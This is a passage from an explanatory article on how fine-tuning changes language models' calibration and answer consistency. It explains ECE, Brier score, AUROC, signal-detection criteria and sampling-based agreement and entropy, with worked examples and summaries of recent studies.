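# How fine-tuning changes a language model's calibration and the consistency of its answers

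## What do calibration, discrimination and threshold mean?

Fine-tuning is any training that a developer gives a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Developers usually judge the result by accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. But accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes more confident in its answers, answers "yes" more often, or gets a different set of questions right.

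*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates two kinds of case, such as right and wrong answers, regardless of the score's scale. A *threshold* is the level of evidence or confidence at which a model, or the person using it, switches from one response to another.

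### The stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model, a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on example answers, which the model learns to imitate token by token.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's probabilities before this training.

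Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The model generates many solutions, the program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones that passed.

Some developers publish a copy of the model after every training stage. OLMo 2 7B, an open model that Laubrock (2026) examined in *Represented but misread*, has four such copies (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR), so a researcher can ask each one the same questions and see at which stage a change appears.

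### Three ways to read confidence

Confidence is the probability that a model gives its own answer. There are three common ways to read it, and they need not agree.

A model's confidence in an answer can be calculated from its token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this gives long answers low scores just because they are long. When the possible answers form a short list, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the labels on the list. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.30, "false" 0.10 and other words the rest, its normalised confidence in "true" is 0.75. For open-ended answers, they ask the model afterwards whether its answer is correct, then divide the probability of the reply it chooses, "Yes" or "No", by the total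 probability of both.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, usually a percentage. This works with systems that do not expose their token probabilities, but the numbers tend to be coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values.

Alternatively, one can ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling, and measure the share of responses that give the most common answer. This share is the agreement rate, and more samples make it more precise.

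How far these readings can diverge is clear from an experiment that Cacioli (2026) reports in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answered 1,000 trivia questions and gave a percentage with each answer. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Its stated numbers hardly separated right answers from wrong ones: they scored 0.554 on AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the probabilities for the first token of the answer scored 0.701 on the same questions. So a statement that some model is overconfident, or that its confidence is uninformative, is incomplete until it names the reading. (A score from ten repeated samples reached 0.999 in the same experiment, but it counted how many samples matched the answer key. Nobody could compute it for a question whose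 answer is unknown, so it is not a fair rival to the other two.)

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

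Here $B_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The best possible ECE is zero. Xie and colleagues use ten bins that each hold the same number of answers. The ECE changes somewhat with the choice of bins, so two values are comparable only if they were computed with the same binning.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in an answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

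$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, for which lower is better, depends on calibration, discrimination and accuracy. A model can lower its score by matching its confidence more closely to its accuracy, or by giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

Two imaginary models from Cacioli show why calibration is not enough. Model A gives 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence never varies, so it can't be used to find the mistakes. Model B gets 80% right, with 95% confidence on each right answer and 60% on each wrong one. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points for the 80% it gets right and 60 points for the 20% it gets wrong, so its ECE is 0.16, far worse than Model A's. Yet discarding its answers below 90% confidence removes every error. The Brier score reverses the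 ECE ranking, with 0.074 for Model B and 0.090 for Model A.

### Measuring discrimination

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, with half credit for ties. If $s_+$ is the confidence in a random right answer and $s_-$ the confidence in a random wrong one, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_+ = s_-)$$

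Model A scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and Model B scores 1. The half credit for ties matters because fine-tuned models often repeat the same high confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) therefore adds a stricter measure that counts only the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A model that always states 100% scores 0.5 on AUROC and 0 on the stricter measure.

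AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it does not change if every score is halved or passed through any other function that keeps their order. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. Applied to a single confidence score, it keeps the order, so it can improve ECE a great deal but, as *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes, it cannot improve AUROC.

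AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tend to receive higher confidence than right ones. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and measured its confidence before it began to reason. This confidence had an average AUROC of 0.32 across four benchmarks for separating the problems the model would solve from those it would not. The timing of the measurement matters as well as the method, because the same model's confidence was useful when measured over its finished solutions. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of those solutions reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

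### Measuring the threshold

AUROC can only be computed from graded scores, but often the only data are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a statement is true, whether a person or an AI wrote a text, or whether a request calls for an outside tool. Researchers analyze such answers with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception. The theory assumes that every input produces some amount of evidence, and that the observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

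Call the inputs for which "yes" is correct *signal* and the others *noise*. The hit rate $H$ is the share of signal inputs to which the model answers "yes". The false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of noise inputs to which it also, wrongly, answers "yes". From these two rates come a measure of discrimination, $d'$ (read "d-prime"), and a measure of the threshold, the criterion $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

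The function $z$ takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, $z(0.50) = 0$, $z(0.69) \approx 0.5$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.31) \approx -0.5$. If the evidence for signal and the evidence for noise follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, $d'$ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A $c$ of zero means no bias, a negative $c$ means a bias towards answering "yes", and a positive $c$ means a bias against it.

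A model with a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% has $d' = 0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$ and $c = 0$. If fine-tuning raises the hit rate to 84% and the false-alarm rate to 50%, $d'$ is still $1 - 0 = 1$, but $c$ falls to $-0.5$. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of signal and noise inputs that the model gets right, falls from 69% to 67%, which most readers of a benchmark table would overlook. But if half the inputs are signal, the share of "yes" answers rises from 50% to 67%.

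The same example explains the change in which questions the model gets right. With 100 inputs of each kind and the evidence for each input unchanged, lowering the threshold turns 15 misses into hits and 19 correct rejections into false alarms. The number of correct answers falls by four, although 34 answers change.

The lower threshold does not change the model's discrimination, but it can raise or lower ordinary accuracy, depending on how many of the inputs are signal. Accuracy falls from 69% to 53% when one input in ten is signal, and rises from 69% to 81% when nine in ten are.

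*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether a request warrants calling an outside tool. Their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, 0.65 for Gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most requests, including many where it should not have. Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often, which can't be inferred from their balanced accuracy. The paper also reports that further training moved the criterion with no significant change in discrimination.

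If a model answers "yes" to everything or to nothing, $z$ is infinite. Researchers add a small constant to the counts to keep $d'$ finite, but the result is then not very informative. Laubrock had a mild form of this problem in a study of whether models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. He instead measured how strongly the model preferred one answer, using the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words, and converted the AUROC of that difference into a $d'$ with the formula $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$. A $d'$ of 1 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

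The other caution is that the bell curves may not be equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, scored the answers of three models by token probability and found that the scores of right answers spread more widely than those of wrong answers in all 42 conditions. Unequal widths can make a pure change of threshold look like a change in discrimination. Suppose that in the example above the signal curve were one and a half times as wide as the noise curve, and the model still began with hits of 69% and false alarms of 31%. Lowering the threshold until false alarms reached 50% would raise hits to only about 80%, and the formula would give a $d'$ of 0.83, down from 1. A small fall in $d'$ alongside a large change in $c$ is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost any ability.

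### Two kinds of discrimination

AUROC and $d'$ both measure how well a score separates two groups of cases. Language model researchers apply them to two quite different pairs of groups.

In Laubrock's study, discrimination is how well the model's answers separate AI-written texts from human ones, and one may call this *class discrimination*. In Cacioli's trivia experiments, it is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is *correctness discrimination*.

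A model can have one kind of discrimination without the other. Suppose a model judges 200 statements, half of them true, with the hit rate of 69% and false-alarm rate of 31% from above. It gets 138 right and 62 wrong, and the $d'$ of its yes/no answers is 1. If it gives 90% confidence with every answer, it has no correctness discrimination, and AUROC is 0.5. If it gives 95% with each of the 138 right answers and 60% with each of the 62 wrong ones, AUROC is 1. $d'$ is the same in both cases because the yes/no answers are the same.

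In signal detection theory, discrimination is called "sensitivity", a word that in machine learning usually means the hit rate alone. Psychologists use "Type 1" for judgments about the input and "Type 2" for judgments about one's own answers, but Cacioli's "Type-1" $d'$ compares right answers with wrong ones, so it measures correctness discrimination despite its name. When a study reports that fine-tuning left sensitivity unchanged, the reader has to check which two groups of cases it compared.

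In Laubrock's data, the final version of Qwen3 8B judged newspaper texts with a $d'$ of −1.01, meaning that it preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for human-written texts than for AI-written ones. Moving the threshold cannot change which texts draw the stronger preference, so a negative $d'$ of this size points to the evidence, rather than the threshold, as the cause.

### Why ECE alone cannot show what changed

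Several different changes in a model can move its ECE by the same amount. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and another 50 with 50% confidence, and gets 80% of the first group and 40% of the second right. The table compares this model with four imaginary fine-tuned versions, each with an ECE of 0.20, twice the original value.

| Version | Confidence in the two groups | Accuracy in the two groups | Overall accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (right vs wrong answers) |
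|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90%, 50% | 80%, 40% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Confidence raised | 95%, 65% | 80%, 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Confidence lowered | 60%, 20% | 80%, 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Same confidence everywhere | 80%, 80% | 80%, 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy lower, confidence unchanged | 90%, 50% | 70%, 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

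Two of the versions differ from the original only in the scale of their confidence, which is higher in one and lower in the other, and a simple rescaling would repair either. The version with the same confidence for every answer has lost its ability to rank answers, which rescaling cannot restore. In the last row, the model's confidence is unchanged, but it has become worse at the task. The Brier score does not show the direction of the error, since it is 0.24 for both an overconfident version and an underconfident one. Showing the direction requires a signed figure, such as the average confidence minus the accuracy, which *The Illusion of Certainty* calls the overconfidence gap.

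A change of scale can harm a user who acts on the model's confidence. A user who accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 60% would accept 50 of the original model's 100 answers, and 80% of those would be right. With the same rule, they would accept all 100 answers from the version with raised confidence, and only 60% would be right, even though that version ranks its answers no worse.

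Published results also show that calibration can improve when discrimination does not. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* describes a method that adjusts a model while it is in use. On a Llama model, it cut ECE from 0.170 to 0.050 and raised AUROC from 0.510 to 0.587. On a Gemma model, it cut ECE by more, from 0.256 to 0.056, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.558 to 0.548. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked three forms of reinforcement learning designed to improve calibration and found that ECE and the Brier score improved during training while AUROC got worse. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give a confidence both before and after reasoning, reports both ECE and AUROC because methods that improve only one can degrade the other.

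Even ECE and AUROC together do not reveal a model's threshold for answering "yes". Suppose each of the two earlier versions with a $d'$ of 1 gives all its answers the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on an even mix of inputs, which is 69% for the first and 67% for the second. Both then have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5 for right against wrong answers. The first still answers "yes" to half of the inputs and the second to two thirds, and this difference appears only in the hit and false-alarm rates.

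## How does asking the same question many times measure confidence and consistency?

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Asking the question many times shows how often the model gets it right and whether it keeps returning to one answer.

### The procedure

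The researcher first fixes the exact prompt and the sampling settings. The main setting is the temperature $T$, which controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token $i$ a raw score of $y_i$, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads probability across more tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

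The model then answers the question $K$ times, each time in a fresh conversation, so that no answer can influence the next. The researcher extracts the final answer, usually a letter, number or short phrase, from each response and groups answers that mean the same thing.

The *per-item success rate* is the share of the $K$ answers that are right, while the agreement rate is the share in the largest group, right or wrong. *Entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If group $a$ holds a share $p_a$ of the answers, the entropy is

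$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

It is zero when all the answers match and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when they all differ.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, giving "Sydney" nine times and "Melbourne" once. The agreement rate is 90%, but the success rate is zero because the capital is Canberra. The table compares this case with three others.

| Ten answers | Success rate | Agreement rate | Entropy |
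|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney 9, Melbourne 1 | 0% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Canberra 9, Sydney 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Canberra 6, Sydney 4 | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Canberra 6, four other cities 1 each | 60% | 60% | 1.23 |

Agreement and entropy don't use an answer key, so they don't distinguish the confident mistake in the top row from the confident right answer below it. The bottom two rows have the same agreement rate, but entropy is higher in the row where the wrong answers are more scattered.

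### How many samples are enough?

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define a model's expected accuracy on a question as the share of right answers it would give if asked infinitely often. The success rate over $K$ samples is an estimate of this quantity. If the true value is $p$ and the samples are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

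| True success rate | Standard error, K = 10 | Standard error, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 70% | 14.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 90% | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. For a question that the model gets right half the time, that is 31 percentage points on each side with ten samples and 10 points with a hundred. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on each side would take about 385 samples.

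The formula is unreliable when a model gets nearly all or nearly none of its answers right. If a model gets ten out of ten right, the estimated standard error is zero, although ten samples aren't enough to show that the model never fails. Yang and colleagues mention the Wilson interval as a better choice for such cases. It runs from 72% to 100% for ten right answers out of ten, and from 96% to 100% for a hundred out of a hundred.

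Yang and colleagues chose 100 samples per question. They drew 200, recomputed their results from random subsets, and found that the Brier scores of the confidence methods they compared had mostly stabilised by 100. But those scores are averages over a whole dataset, so the errors on single questions largely cancel out. A study of individual questions needs more samples for the same precision, especially if it compares two versions of a model, because both estimates are uncertain.

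The agreement rate is also too high when $K$ is small. If a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, its true agreement rate is 50%, but one answer will usually be ahead by chance in a set of samples, so the average measured rate is 62% with ten samples and 54% with a hundred. Some studies instead count the questions on which all $K$ answers match, and this share falls as $K$ grows. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 90% of the time, all its answers will match 59% of the time with five samples and 35% of the time with ten. Figures from studies with different numbers of samples are therefore hard to compare.

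### Agreement as a confidence score

If seven out of ten answers match, a researcher can treat 70% as the model's confidence in that answer. The researcher can then test this confidence for calibration like any other, by marking the most common answer right or wrong. The "Sydney" example counts as a wrong answer given with 90% confidence.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested agreement between repeated responses as a measure of confidence, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models to questions in science and mathematics. They took 250 questions from each of seven datasets and drew ten responses to every prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately and judged it correct or incorrect, and confidence was the share of the ten judgments that agreed. Of the four methods they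 compared, only agreement was well calibrated. The other three were the model's stated probability, the token probability of "true" when the model judged its own answer, and a score computed from the probabilities of the individual tokens in the response.

That result holds for tasks where the answers are easy to compare, and at a single fixed temperature. Müller and colleagues note that agreement can be a less reliable measure of confidence when the model makes the same mistake every time, the question is ambiguous, or the answers are grouped incorrectly. They saw no sign that any of these problems was systematic in their data, but they expect grouping to be harder for open-ended questions.

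Yang and colleagues point out that a confidence score can have two different targets. One is whether a particular response is right, and the other is the success rate on the question. Suppose a model has a success rate of 70% on a question and the score is also 70%. Measured against the success rate, the error is zero. Measured against single responses, the squared error is $0.3^2$ when the response is right and $0.7^2$ when it is wrong, which averages 0.21. In general, for a confidence $s$ in the question as a whole and a response whose outcome $y$ is 1 if right and 0 if wrong,

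$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-y)^2\bigr] = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is the randomness of the responses, which no score for the question as a whole can remove. Yang and colleagues recommend the success rate as the target for predicting how well a model will do on a question, for example to decide how many attempts to make. For judging one answer already given, they recommend that answer's correctness as the target.

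### What distorts the measurement

Success and agreement rates depend on the temperature at which the model is sampled. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "A" with probability 70% and "B" with probability 30%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 84% and 16%, and at temperature zero the answer is always "A". If "B" is correct, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduces the success rate from 30% to zero and raises agreement to 100%.

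Average accuracy can hide the effect of temperature. Yang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and its average accuracy was 65% at temperature 1.0 and 66% at 0.25. But its success rates on individual questions differed between the two settings by about 14 points (root mean square), more than sampling noise would produce with 100 samples per question. Developers also recommend different temperatures for different models. In this study they were 0.6 for Olmo 3 7B, 0.7 for Qwen3 8B and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b, so comparing the models' agreement at these settings partly compares the temperatures.

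Some responses contain no answer that a program can extract, perhaps because the model reached its length limit or didn't follow the required format. If six responses out of ten are right, one is wrong and three break off early, the success rate is 60% if the researcher counts the incomplete responses as wrong and 86% if the researcher leaves them out. A third option is to label them all "no answer", but the matching labels can produce high agreement on a question that the model rarely answers.

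Free-text answers need a rule for deciding which ones are equivalent. If a model answers "Canberra" five times and "Canberra, ACT" five times, a rule that requires identical wording gives an agreement rate of 50% instead of 100%. A rule that is too loose merges answers that differ, such as two nearby dates. *Semantic entropy*, a widely used variant, groups responses by meaning before computing the entropy. If another model judges which responses mean the same thing, its mistakes affect the score.

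### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Atil, Chittams and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Stability*, ran eight benchmark tasks five times each at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and found that accuracy differed by up to 10 points between runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, Llama 3 70B gave the same answer in all five runs only 39% of the time. The wording varied more than the answers did. On a logic task, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all five runs on every question, but the same full text on only 15% of them.

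The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258.

The order changes from one run to the next mostly because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the software may split up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to this cause. Each calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which other requests share the batch. A fixed seed does not help because it controls only the random draws.

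The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, unless two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse the order, and after that word the two texts may have little in common. Probabilities are also least stable when tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. In four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token fluctuated roughly 5 to 11 times as much in BF16 as in FP16, a 16-bit number format that keeps more digits.

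Repeating a question at temperature zero measures how often rounding changes the choice between nearly tied options, not how uncertain the model is. In the recipe example, greedy decoding on a perfectly repeatable system would produce "eggs" every time, an agreement rate of 100%. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce "eggs" about half the time and "butter" about half the time, which fairly reflects the model's uncertainty. Estimating a success rate requires sampling at a temperature above zero.

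Engineers can remove most of the numerical variation with software that performs its sums in the same order whatever the batch. Serving systems have begun to include such software, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Joshi and colleagues object to making deterministic output the default, partly because it is slower and partly because a single fixed answer per prompt hides rare failures. However, researchers measuring a model can still draw random samples of its answers on a system whose arithmetic is repeatable.

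### Ten repetitions of two benchmarks

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked 26 models every question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge with four options per question, and MedQA has 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams with five options each. The researchers called a question consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched.

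They chose this cutoff because a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time would almost always meet it. But less consistent models often meet it too. A model that gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time meets the cutoff 74% of the time, and one that does so 80% of the time meets it 38% of the time.

On MMLU-Redux at temperature 0.3, most models with up to 8 billion parameters answered between 52% and 79% of the questions consistently. The three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters answered 96% to 99% consistently, though Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models may have seen the benchmark during training. Higher temperatures sharply reduced consistency in some small models. The base version of Llama 3 8B answered 53% of questions consistently at 0.3 but only 11% at 1.0. Its overall accuracy at 0.3 varied little between runs, averaging 59.0% with a standard deviation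 of 0.4 points, even though it was inconsistent on almost half the questions.

The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which its developer had fine-tuned to follow requests, was consistent on 79% of the questions at temperature 0.3. Pinhanez and colleagues compared four medically fine-tuned models with their original versions on MedQA. The table shows their results at temperature 0.3 as shares of all questions.

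| Fine-tuned model | Parent model | Consistent (fine-tuned / parent) | Consistent and right (fine-tuned / parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 v20 | Llama 3 8B | 96% / 72% | 71% / 38% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88% / 87% | 66% / 50% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 75% / 79% | 25% / 23% |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Llama 1 7B | 49% / 20% | 14% / 0% |

Consistency rose a great deal in the two pairs where the parent was a base model. Of the two pairs where the parent was already instruction-tuned, consistency barely changed in one and fell slightly in the other. Four pairs with different training data are too few to establish a rule. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as about two thirds of BioMistral's were.

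Some of the figures may be unreliable. Llama 1 7B was consistent on 16% to 20% of the questions at every temperature, but almost never right on them. A model that always chose the same arbitrary option would be right about a fifth of the time. This discrepancy may be because the parser gave the same label to every response it couldn't parse. The results also contain apparent misprints, such as identical MMLU-Redux figures for two Granite models of different sizes.

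### Predicting errors from answer entropy

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy can identify wrong answers without an answer key. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and drew five samples at temperature 0.7 for each of the 520 combinations of prompt and model. The prompts were 50 grade-school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions, and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They counted the most common of the five answers as the model's answer.

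When all five samples agreed, 9.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 61.6% when any differed. Entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC that ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, so unanimous answers still accounted for 40 of the 101 errors. No measure of disagreement could have caught those 40, because the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

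The overall figures combine uneven results across tasks. AUROC was 0.96 for the constraint prompts, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.66 for multiple choice. But for the constraint prompts, the extracted "answer" was whether the response satisfied the constraint, which was also how the response was graded. Entropy was therefore calculated from the grades themselves, so the mathematics and multiple-choice figures are a better guide to how well entropy works when the right answer is unknown.

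Arana and colleagues also let the models abstain whenever entropy exceeded a cutoff. With any cutoff up to 0.5, the models answered 81.0% of the prompts and were right on 90.5% of those. The results were stable because there were so few samples. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the lowest entropy above zero, for a four-to-one split, is just over 0.5, so any lower cutoff admits only unanimous answers. The stability therefore doesn't show, as the researchers thought, that the cutoff needs no careful tuning. Raising it to 0.6 admitted the four-to-one splits, and accuracy fell to 84.2%. These figures imply that the majority answer was right in only about 46% of the four-to-one cases, although the agreement rate was 80%, which is poor calibration even allowing for there being only about 70 such cases.

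## What does supervised fine-tuning do to calibration?

Base models tend to be well calibrated, but their fine-tuned versions are often overconfident. Preference training and reinforcement learning cause part of this difference, but supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model overconfident, even though it uses the same loss function as pretraining.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

The loss in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averaging this over the training text gives the *cross-entropy*. Suppose a sentence about Australia's capital continues with "Canberra" in 70% of the training texts and with "Sydney" in the other 30%. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of $q$ and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

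$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this function, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.61. The loss is higher for a less confident model (0.69 at $q = 0.5$) and for a more confident one (0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99). Cross-entropy is therefore, like the Brier score, a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities equal the true ones.

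### From tokens to whole answers

On a multiple-choice question, the whole answer can be one token, so calibrated token probabilities are enough for calibrated answers. On an open question, the model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the loss has no term for the meaning these share. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain when calibration should still extend to meaning. They measure confidence as the probability of the largest group of responses with the same meaning, which is the agreement rate with unlimited samples.

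Their argument starts from a model that is miscalibrated. Suppose that on all the questions where the largest group has a probability of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its probability to 60% on those questions, and scaling up the other answers to fill the gap, would reduce the average loss per question by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

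For the adjustment to be easy, the model must also have some internal estimate, before it writes anything, of how likely it is to end up at each answer. This is because it writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to start changing probabilities at the first token. It doesn't need to identify the right answer. A model can plausibly make this estimate for a trivia question, but not for a mathematics problem that it hasn't yet worked through.

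To test this, the researchers drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, with five worked examples in each prompt. They used two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions, and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the responses. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

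A second experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of that model's answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics, calibration was better where the add-on predicted this distribution more accurately.

The theory only covers questions that resemble the training text. A model trained on text that often repeats a popular misconception can give the wrong answer with high confidence, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from such misconceptions.

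### Why confidence keeps rising

Since SFT also minimises cross-entropy, the theory allows a model to stay calibrated through it. Results from one family of Mistral 7B models are consistent with this. The version trained with SFT alone was better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was strongly miscalibrated.

The loss that matters for calibration is the loss on new questions. Developers of base models watch this loss and stop training before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, whose developers care about the error rate and often keep training while the loss on new images rises. Fine-tuning a language model for accuracy on a particular task risks the same rise in loss.

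An SFT dataset usually gives one target answer per question. Once the model gives that answer the highest probability, accuracy on the question can't improve, but the loss can still fall. The loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ at a confidence of 0.9 and $-\ln 0.99 = 0.010$ at 0.99, a tenfold reduction for the same answer. Each training step raises the target's score by an amount proportional to one minus its probability, which shrinks as confidence grows but never reaches zero.

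The table shows the effect on a task with two options, for a model that gets 80% of new questions right and is equally confident in all its answers.

| Confidence | Loss on a training question it gets right | Average loss on new questions | ECE on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.929 | 0.19 |

The training loss is lowest in the bottom row, but the loss on new questions is lowest in the top row, because a wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6. Accuracy is 80% in every row, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the difference.

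### Training on what the model already knows

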